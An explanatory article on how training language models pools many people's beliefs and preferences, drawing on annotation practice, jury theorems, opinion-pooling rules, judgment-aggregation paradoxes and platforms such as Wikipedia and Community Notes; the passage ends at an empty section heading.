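# Pooling many people's knowledge and beliefs in the training of language models

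## What is being pooled, and where does it enter training?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the text and judgments of very many people, who know different things, hold contradictory beliefs and want different things. Training combines their contributions into one model. This is a form of pooling, or aggregation, which turns many people's judgments into one result by some rule. Economists and political theorists have long studied such rules for juries, markets and elections. The rule is often harder to see in a language model. A developer may choose it, or it may follow from how much text each person wrote.

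Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment from the state to every resident, would help the economy, and whether the country should introduce one. People disagree about whether recipients would work fewer hours and whether rents would rise. Those questions have answers, even if nobody has established them yet. People also disagree about how much growth a country should give up to reduce poverty, which evidence alone can't settle. Finally, they disagree about how the chatbot should respond. Some want it to recommend a policy, while others want it only to lay out the arguments.

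A belief is what a person holds to be true, with more or less confidence. An economist who expects employment to fall by two per cent has a belief, and it may be wrong. Knowledge is narrower, because the person has to be right and have grounds for it. A payroll clerk who watched what workers in one town did when their benefits changed may know how those workers responded. A preference is what a person wants a model to say or do, and two people can have different preferences without either being mistaken.

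A rule that works for combining beliefs can fail for preferences, and vice versa. If a thousand people estimate a policy's effect on employment, errors in opposite directions may cancel and leave an average close to the truth. If half of them want the chatbot to recommend the policy and half want it to stay neutral, there is no true value for an average to approach, and a lukewarm recommendation may please nobody. Voting rules normally count every voter equally, but Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a developer might reasonably give experienced evaluators more weight. Giving them more weight is easier to defend for a question about employment than for one about fairness. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) make the same distinction in economic theory in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective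 uncertainty*. They treat forming a group's beliefs as an epistemic problem and weighing its members' welfare as an ethical one, and see no reason for one theorem to solve both.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Distinguishing beliefs from preferences matters even when everyone gives the same answer. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Philippe Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country offered a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and habits to replace a way of life it dislikes. The other group loves that way of life but wants the bridge for convenience, expecting it to change very little. Mongin calls this agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation paying for the bridge no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

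People can support basic income for opposing reasons. One person may favour it because they expect the state to then close its welfare offices, while another expects it to strengthen workers and enlarge the state. If both were asked to choose between two chatbot answers, they might pick the one that recommends the policy, and the training data would contain two matching votes.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more, so both would vote to fight, although they cannot both be right. Yet the average of the two men's values is −2 whoever wins, and 0 if the duel is called off. Gilboa and his co-authors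 conclude only that the men's agreement cannot justify the duel, not that it must not happen. They propose requiring society to respect unanimity (strictly, unanimous indifference between two options) only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They proved that society must then combine people's beliefs in one weighted sum and their values in another.

Data collection can erase the difference between agreeing for the same reasons and agreeing for different ones. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models take consistent positions on controversial issues, told its human raters to count two people as agreeing if both call something wrong, whatever their reasons. That instruction is sensible for checking which side an answer takes, but using it to decide what a model should recommend would discard the information that Mongin thinks decisive.

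Shared beliefs can mislead too, because a stated belief leaves out the knowledge behind it. Mongin shows this with an urn of balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew white reasons that the other person probably drew black, making the total one, and answers "odd" with 90 per cent confidence. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. Averaging the two beliefs gives 90 per cent for the wrong answer, although together the two people knew enough to find the right one. If they had heard each other's answers, each could have drawn the observer's conclusion.

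The best-known argument about this kind of private knowledge is in the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. Hayek granted that experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is half empty or which machine is idle. This knowledge exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among many people. A planning board can't get it from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences matter locally. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people with local knowledge, and saw prices as the signal that connects them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, and few of them need to know why the price rose.

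A language model is trained on far more of what people have written than any planning board could collect. But a shipper may never write down which vessel is half empty, and even if he does, the vessel will have sailed before the next training run. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates Hayek's case and stresses that such knowledge changes quickly as well as being scattered among many people. Unspoken skill may be less of an obstacle than it was, as long as experts' decisions are recorded. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer experts' unstated know-how from their decisions and turn it into steps for novices.

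### Where people's input enters a model

People's knowledge and beliefs first enter training during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The contributors are whoever wrote that text, from labour economists to people arguing about welfare on a forum. Hardly any of them wrote it for this purpose, and most have no way of knowing whether their words are included. Nobody weights the contributors individually, so people who wrote more count for more, unless the developers, who choose and filter the sources, remove their text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Steve Coyne, 2026) explains that a model fresh from pretraining tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contains, including harmful ones. Developers therefore continue with post-training, the later stages that shape how the model answers.

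Some post-training data consists of example answers. Annotators, the people who rate, rank or comment on a model's answers for training or testing, may also write the reply a good chatbot would give, and the model learns to imitate it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), who survey such data in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, note that annotators can also rewrite a model's answer or explain what is wrong with it. These contributors know they are shaping a model, though they may not know which one or how. The developer writes their instructions and decides whose examples to keep.

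Comparisons require less work from the annotator, who reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If several annotators judged the same answers, someone has to choose a rule for combining their judgments, such as majority vote. If each annotator judged different answers, training the reward model combines their judgments through a calculation that few annotators see. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences.

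Developers have recruited annotators through online job marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but some people supply comparisons without being hired. Kirk and colleagues describe a Stanford dataset built from upvotes on Reddit. Its documentation treats an upvote as a sign of helpfulness, although nobody had asked the voters to judge that, and they might have upvoted a comment because it was funny. Another dataset comes from a public website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers, but the site doesn't define "better".

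Far fewer people write behaviour specifications, the documents that say how a model should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written parts of that company's specification, anyone on the staff can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The specification makes objectivity a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. On the basic-income question, these writers probably have more influence than any annotator. OpenAI says it writes such choices down because intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot by itself determine which trade-offs between values to make.

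Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. Its researchers chose the principles for the first version, in 2022, in what they called a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. A model then compared pairs of answers using those principles, and its judgments replaced human comparisons. Coyne points out that this brings back the views of the people who wrote the pretraining text, since a model learns what counts as "harmful" from how people have used the word.

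Users also contribute after release. OpenAI says complaints, feedback forms and published criticism have led to many changes in the Model Spec, and companies have also held public consultations on such documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions plans to add cases from real-world use to the company's tests. Someone whose odd request inspires a test question may not know they are contributing, unlike someone who fills in a form. The company decides what to do with all these contributions. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) treats this as a question of power, because whoever controls a model's outputs decides which kinds of online knowledge it reproduces and which views it suppresses.

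### Three roles for an annotator

Two developers can collect identical comparisons and mean quite different things by them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator can play.

In the first, extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the annotators' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments as a soft threshold for selecting annotators.

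Annotators can also supply evidence, when their judgments give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a word offensive. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not screen them for agreement. They hoped for some "wisdom of the crowd".

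When annotators have authority, their choices count because of who they are, whether or not those choices are correct, much as a legislature's votes do. Coyne's example is jury learning, a method for classifying toxic comments that models each annotator separately and lets the user choose which groups should decide and in what proportions. The example fits imperfectly, because Coyne thinks annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by them, whereas in jury learning the user picks the jury. Coyne also argues that people who work for a developer can still have authority over it, since governments set up independent agencies and then accept their decisions.

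The role determines what counts as an error. Say an annotator prefers an answer which states that a basic income would reduce employment, and the designers disagree. Under extension the annotator has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule it. Under evidence the mistake may be the designers' own, and only the facts about employment can show whose it is. If the annotators are instead deciding, with authority, whether the chatbot should take a side at all, a minority vote is no error. What can go wrong is the choice of voters or the way of counting. Coyne derives different practical advice for each case:

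| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Noise | A yes-or-no label usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Someone is probably wrong | A yes-or-no label is often defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Part of what the designers want to measure | Keep the percentages |
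| Authority | A random or representative group | Normal; the voting rule must settle it | A moral question, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

In practice, it is often unclear what is being pooled. Kirk and colleagues found a 2019 OpenAI paper that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, expresses the hope that the "noise" can be averaged away. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to judge this by company policy, their own standards or community standards. Some of the low agreement between annotators in published work may come from people interpreting their instructions differently.

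Experts do not always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated chatbots' answers about mental health differently because their clinical philosophies differed. An average of their scores would not reflect any of those philosophies.

The rule for handling disagreement between raters affects the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five such rules. Compared with a control model, toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they used the majority vote, 0.146 when they picked one rating at random, and 0.039 when they kept only the items on which all raters agreed. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That seems right, though requiring full agreement also shrinks the training set,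 which may explain part of that rule's poor result.

Coyne proposes splitting annotation by type of question instead of collecting one overall verdict. Designers could settle a chatbot's tone, experts could check its facts, and a representative group could decide when it should take a stand on politics. Coyne would even let that group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. That question has a factual answer, but Coyne counts refusing to give it as a political choice. Some readers will object that a majority could then vote to have a model withhold a plain fact.

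Splitting the work also means that someone has to decide how much each group's contribution counts. For example, economists might push the model towards saying that a basic income would cut employment, while a public panel pushes it towards saying less. Coyne concedes this problem and suggests asking whether the weighting decision, too, belongs to the designers, to people with evidence or to people with authority.

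## When is a pooled judgment better than its members' judgments?

The oldest precise answer is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

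If three people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With eleven such people the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. As more people vote, the share of correct votes settles near 60 per cent, so the majority is more likely to be right. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, the share settles near 40 per cent and the majority is usually wrong. The majority is then right about 25 per cent of the time with eleven people and about 2 per cent with 101, so any one of them would do better alone.

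The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is such an answer to whether a basic income would reduce employment, but there may not be one to whether a chatbot should recommend a basic income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters can be unsure which kind of question they face. For example, voters in a presidential election may be judging which candidate would best serve the public good, or they may be saying which one they prefer.

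Larger groups can also do worse if the added members know less. If one person is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, a majority vote of the three is right about 79 per cent of the time. The group should defer to its best member, but it has to know who that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that stand-ins for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead. A developer choosing annotators has the same difficulty.

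### Errors that people share

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent. The voters may still have read the same newspaper, learned the same method or heard the same lying witness. Anything that affects several people's judgments makes them tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the published evidence on basic income is sound. Each reader judges correctly 70 per cent of the time if it is sound, but only 30 per cent of the time if it is misleading. Overall, each reader is still right 60 per cent of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority in a group of eleven is now right about 71 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 75 per cent instead of 98. A million readers would do no better, because when the evidence is misleading, the majority of a large group is almost sure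 to be wrong.

The readers are independent once the evidence is fixed, but applying the theorem on that basis requires each of them to be right more often than not whatever the evidence, even when it misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and presents a weaker theorem that avoids it. This theorem requires only that people *tend* to be competent, meaning that a 70 per cent chance of being right is at least as common as a 30 per cent chance, 60 at least as common as 40, and so on. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

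Numerical estimates have a similar ceiling, and it is easy to derive. Suppose each person's estimate has variance s² (the average squared size of its error, if there is no systematic bias), and any two people's errors have correlation r, between 0 and 1. Each error can then be split into a shared part with variance r·s² and a private part with variance (1−r)·s². Averaging n estimates leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the private part by n. The variance of the average is therefore

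s²(r + (1−r)/n),

which never falls below r·s², however many people join.

Suppose economists' estimates of an employment effect typically miss by four percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The average of ten estimates then typically misses by about 2.3 points, and the average of a thousand by about 2.0. Four economists with independent errors would do as well as the thousand. Finding people who rely on different sources can therefore help more than finding more people. With ten people, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the variance of the average by about two-thirds. If everyone's estimates are biased in the same direction, the average is biased too, however large the group.

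### An ox and 144 students

The classic case of a crowd outdoing its members comes from a livestock exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 usable entries. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight, and the median was 1,208. Only one entrant did as well as the mean, and about half of the others missed by 35 pounds or more. Galton's own report, *Vox Populi* (1907), gave the median as 1,207 pounds and the ox's weight as 1,198, and these copying errors are still repeated.

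Galton's result came from a single ox, and conditions were good. The entrants wrote their guesses on separate cards and competed for a prize, and many of them knew cattle. According to *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, the botanist Perry-Coste objected at the time that Galton had measured the judgment of experts, since butchers and farmers made their living by judging animals' weight.

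In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people learn one another's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, seated them in separate cubicles and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. After each round, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and no information about others' answers on the remaining two.

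The mean of the students' first guesses was 838 murders, far above the true count of 198, because a few of them guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and so gives extreme values less weight, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms. They also used the fact that, for any set of guesses, the squared error of the group's average is smaller than the individuals' average squared error by exactly the variance of the guesses.

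When students saw the others' answers, their guesses became much more similar, while the group's error fell only slightly. The identity implies that the typical student became more accurate, though the paper's title obscures this. The crowd became less useful to an outsider because the true answer moved towards the edge of the range of guesses, and sometimes out of it. Students also grew more confident, although the group knew hardly more than before, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

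Other evidence suggests that social influence can improve accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), a reply to the Zurich experiment, cites earlier work in which people who received statistics or arguments from the previous round became more accurate than people who received nothing. A mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) suggests that the effect depends on how accurate and varied the crowd is to begin with.

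The Zurich data also show why the choice of average matters. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, favour the median, since a few wild guesses cannot move it far. It is also harder to manipulate. Someone who believes employment would fall by two per cent, and expects the others to say one, can pull a mean towards two by saying five. Exaggerating this way gains nothing under a median, because how far a guess lies above or below the median has no effect on it.

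Dietrich and List prove a version of the jury theorem for medians. It requires each person to be more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. If people are also independent and equally competent, the median becomes ever more likely to be exactly right as the group grows. The Zurich students would not have met these requirements, since their median first guess was too low on all six questions. A larger group of similar students would probably have settled more firmly on answers that were too low.

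### Pooling probabilities

People often hold beliefs with some degree of confidence instead of giving a single vote or number. One economist might put the probability that a basic income would reduce employment at 0.80, and another might put it at 0.95.

Linear pooling averages the probabilities and can give some people more weight. With equal weights the result is 0.875. Next-word prediction, which a later section examines, comes close to this familiar method.

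Logarithmic, or geometric, pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possible answer and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For "employment falls" the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.95), about 0.872. For "employment does not fall" it is √(0.20 × 0.05), or 0.10. Dividing 0.872 by the total of 0.972 gives a pooled probability of about 0.90 that employment falls. With unequal weights, the method raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight before multiplying.

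Both results lie between the two economists' own figures, as any average must. But suppose both economists started at even odds and then each studied different data. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, so the first one's data must have favoured a fall in employment by 4 to 1. The second one's must have favoured it by 19 to 1. If the two sets of data are independent, the odds multiply to 76 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. Together the economists have more evidence than either has alone, and they should be more confident than either.

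Suppose a new survey's results are four times as likely if employment would hold up as if it would fall. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, anyone who accepts the survey should divide their odds of a fall by four. The economists could pool their judgments and then revise the pooled figure, or each could revise first and then pool. Logarithmic pooling gives about 0.69 in either order. Linear pooling gives 0.64 if they pool first and 0.66 if they revise first.

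Statisticians call this property of logarithmic pooling external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release evidence.

Linear pooling has a different defence, which rests on two conditions. The group's probability for any event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and whenever all members have identical opinions, the group must adopt them. Dietrich and List report a proof from around 1980 that only linear pooling satisfies both conditions when there are more than two possible states of the world. The first condition has a democratic appeal and lets a committee deal with one question at a time, but each member must then have the same weight on every question. A committee can't give the labour economist more weight on employment and the housing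 economist more weight on rents without risking probabilities that don't add up.

The best pooling rule depends on why the members disagree, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. If both economists have read the same studies but interpret them differently, Dietrich and List consider logarithmic pooling reasonable, and if both arrive at 0.90, the group's probability should also be 0.90. If they have separate evidence, their agreement on 0.90 supports a higher probability, and the group should pool by multiplication.

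Multiplying requires knowing where people started, because otherwise the group counts their common starting point twice. Had both economists begun at 0.80, the first would have learned nothing from the data, and the right pooled figure would be 0.95, not 0.99. If their evidence partly overlaps, neither rule is right. The online discussion *Aggregating forecasts* describes a rough remedy that forecasters use. They take the geometric mean of the odds and push it further from even odds by a factor fitted to past forecasts. The fitted factors ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, where a factor of 1 would leave the mean unchanged.

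Even people with separate evidence can mislead a group if they answer too coarse a question. In the earlier urn example, two people who had both drawn white were each 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer, "odd". Multiplying their probabilities, even with the right starting point, would raise that to more than 99 per cent, because the two draws are not independent given whether the total is odd or even. If each person instead gave a probability for every combination of balls, multiplying would identify the right one, two whites. Asking for more than one number can therefore matter more than the pooling rule. The "surprisingly popular" method, discussed later, for example, also asks people to predict one another's answers.

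In principle, an observer could solve the problem completely by treating the members' opinions as data and working out how probable each combination of opinions would be in every possible state of the world. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a model or agree on one. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which the observer's answer is the same as the logarithmic pool, but they call these conditions restrictive.

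### When the questions are connected

Groups rarely settle one question in isolation. A court may have to decide whether a valid contract existed (P), whether the defendant's conduct was of a kind that would breach it (Q), and whether the defendant is liable, which under the law requires both (P and Q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this case from legal scholarship, with three judges who vote as follows:

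| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The dilemma is related to the majority cycles that can arise when people vote on preferences, although the judges here express no preferences. Something similar could happen if a developer asked annotators to vote separately on each step of a chatbot's argument and on its conclusion.

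Averaging estimates, like majority voting, can give inconsistent results even when each person's judgments are consistent. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals their output per worker times their number of workers. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. The means are inconsistent too. Multiplying the mean output per worker by the mean number of workers gives €3,090 billion, but the mean estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion.

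List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any group of two or more people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept either a statement or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule for combining such judgments can always give the group complete, consistent and logically closed judgments while also meeting three conditions:

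- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: swapping the members' judgments among them does not change the result.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

The three judges show why. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two accept each statement, and systematicity means the group must treat the three statements alike. If the group accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all of them, it has to accept "P and Q" while rejecting both P and Q, which is also a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the voting threshold would not help.

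Dietrich and List extend the result to quantities, for problems in which at least three issues constrain one another. They replace systematicity with weaker conditions, one of which still requires the group to settle each issue from the members' views on that issue alone. Dropping this requirement is the most popular way to avoid the result, but they show that doing so can give members a reason to misreport their views.

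### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The court would then find the defendant liable and could give coherent reasons for its ruling, but two of its three judges would disagree with the outcome. This procedure can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each premise gets two votes out of three, so the procedure requires them to give up the pay rise. But all three employees oppose this, because each rejects a different premise.

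The procedure also gives people an incentive to misreport their judgments. Judge 1, who thinks the defendant isn't liable, could get that result by falsely denying that there was a contract. Somebody also has to decide which statements count as premises. In a court, the law settles this, but Dietrich and List note that in a complex system such as an economy, there may be no clear line between what is basic and what is derived.

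A group can instead vote only on the conclusion. The defendant is then not held liable, and most of the judges agree with that outcome, but the court has no collective view on the premises. It can't tell the losing party whether there was no contract or no breach, and later courts have no reasoning to follow. A chatbot trained only on votes about conclusions would similarly lack collective reasons for them.

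Another option is to choose the consistent set of judgments that is closest overall to the members' judgments, for instance by counting disagreements. The group's view on one statement may then depend on votes about another. In the court's case, this method ends in a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's full set of views produces four disagreements in total. One of those sets finds the defendant liable and the other two don't.

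Majority voting does produce consistent judgments if people disagree in a sufficiently orderly way. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved this for groups whose members can be placed in a line so that, on every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments are then the same as those of the person in the middle, and are consistent because that person's are. No such line exists for the three judges. One would exist if Judge 2 had rejected both premises, and the majority would then have adopted Judge 1's views. This approach gives up universal domain, because the group has no guarantee that its members will disagree in this way.

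The group could also give up anonymity and always follow one member, which guarantees consistency but discards everything the others know. Or it could give up completeness and accept only what every member accepts. This is also consistent, but the three judges are not unanimous on the contract, the breach or the defendant's liability, so the court would have no view on any of them.

Dietrich and List show that on factual questions, if people are independent and competent on every issue, a group's median judgments become more likely to be consistent as the group grows, because they approach the truth, which is consistent. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic. A group whose members share misleading evidence can remain inconsistent however large it is.

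## How do existing platforms combine many people's contributions?

Pooling rules combine judgments that people have already made. A platform also has to collect those judgments from volunteers who choose what to work on, and deal with mistakes and sabotage. Wikipedia, Foldit (a protein-folding game) and Community Notes (the fact-checking programme on the social network X) do this in quite different ways. A later section covers another approach, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

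| | What a person contributes | How the platform combines it | What catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Edits to a shared article | Each edit changes the current text; editors discuss disputes | Sourcing rules, and other editors who can undo any change |
| Foldit | A folded protein shape, or an improvement to a teammate's | Players build on one another's best shapes | A computed score, then laboratory tests |
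| Community Notes | Notes on posts, and ratings of notes | A statistical model scores each note | The need for support across viewpoints |

### Wikipedia and Foldit

Almost anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article, and the latest version stands until somebody changes it again. An editor who writes that a basic income reduces employment needs a reliable published source, and if someone objects, whoever wants to keep the sentence must find one. Where sources disagree, editors are supposed to describe each significant view in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors who disagree about the effects of a basic income can therefore still agree on an article that describes what different economists expect.

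Wikipedia's rules also forbid original research. A payroll clerk who saw how workers in one town responded to a change in benefits could not add that to an article until somebody had published it. Wikipedia pools what reputable publishers have already published, so it misses much of the local knowledge that interested Hayek and repeats any errors its sources share.

When two Wikipedia editors keep undoing each other's changes, they are expected to discuss the dispute on the article's discussion page. Neither may undo the other's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. They can invite outsiders to comment, and an uninvolved editor may then decide which side has the better arguments under the site's policies, rather than simply counting votes. Because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, undoing vandalism takes far less work than writing an article.

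In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 Wikipedia science articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found an average of about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, which disputed the method. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from the pages they worked on and found that articles tended to be better when both left-wing and right-wing editors had contributed. The researchers did not assign editors at random, so the political mix may not fully explain the difference in quality.

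In Foldit, a game that University of Washington researchers released in 2008, players try to find the shape into which a protein folds. They pull and twist a chain on the screen, and the game scores the result by its estimated energy, since natural shapes tend to have low energy. Players learn at once whether a move helped, and nobody has to vote on it. In 2011 players produced a usable model of an enzyme from a monkey virus within about three weeks, after specialists had failed for more than a decade. The successful model came from a team whose members had improved one another's work.

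*United We Align*, an online research agenda on using collective human intelligence to make AI safe, credits the success of the protein-folding game Foldit to splitting the problem into small local tasks, and reports that output grew in proportion to the number of players. But players often work on the whole protein and take turns improving it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, has since overtaken players at predicting the structures of existing proteins, and Foldit's developers have added it to the game. Players have also designed new proteins, and 56 of the 146 designs tested in a 2019 study folded stably. Foldit relies on a score that roughly tracks whether a solution is correct, and questions of preference have no such score.

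### How Community Notes chooses a note

On Community Notes, contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Everyone on X sees a note only if it scores well enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, set out the scoring model. It predicts the rating that contributor u will give note n as

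μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The first term, μ, is a general average for all ratings, i_u is the contributor's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness, which becomes its score. The last two numbers place the contributor and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The program infers these positions from who tends to agree with whom, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing, and in practice they match political leanings fairly closely.

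The program fits the model by finding the numbers that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real ratings, plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint number. Because the penalty on helpfulness is weighted five times as heavily as the penalty on viewpoint, the model explains as much of the ratings as it can by shared viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness term accounts only for what is left over.

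According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note currently needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint number between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after the note is created.

Suppose the general average is 0.2, all contributors are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-wing contributors are at −1 and right-wing ones at +1. Two notes on a post about basic income each receive 40 ratings, 30 of them "helpful" and 10 "not helpful". On the first note, 30 left-wing contributors vote "helpful" and 10 right-wing contributors vote "not helpful". On the second, 20 contributors from each side vote, and 15 on each side vote "helpful".

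For the first note, a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit every rating exactly. The predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Viewpoint makes no difference to the second note's ratings, so its helpfulness is its average rating minus the general average, 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. The penalty then reduces both scores. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness, which multiplies each score by 40/49. The first note fails with a score of about 0.24 and the second passes with 0.45, although an ordinary vote would have treated them alike.

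The same penalty delays good notes. With the same even support, the second note would need 24 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte found that a third of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every condition of the main model except the score had good enough ratings but too few of them. An extra favourable rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its score.

The program also screens raters. The original version ran the model once, dropped raters if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the provisional results, and ran the model again. This removes careless or hostile raters, but it could also remove people who are right when most others are wrong.

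Requiring support across viewpoints guards against errors shared by people on one side of the main political divide, but a note that repeats a mistaken belief that left and right share can still pass.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

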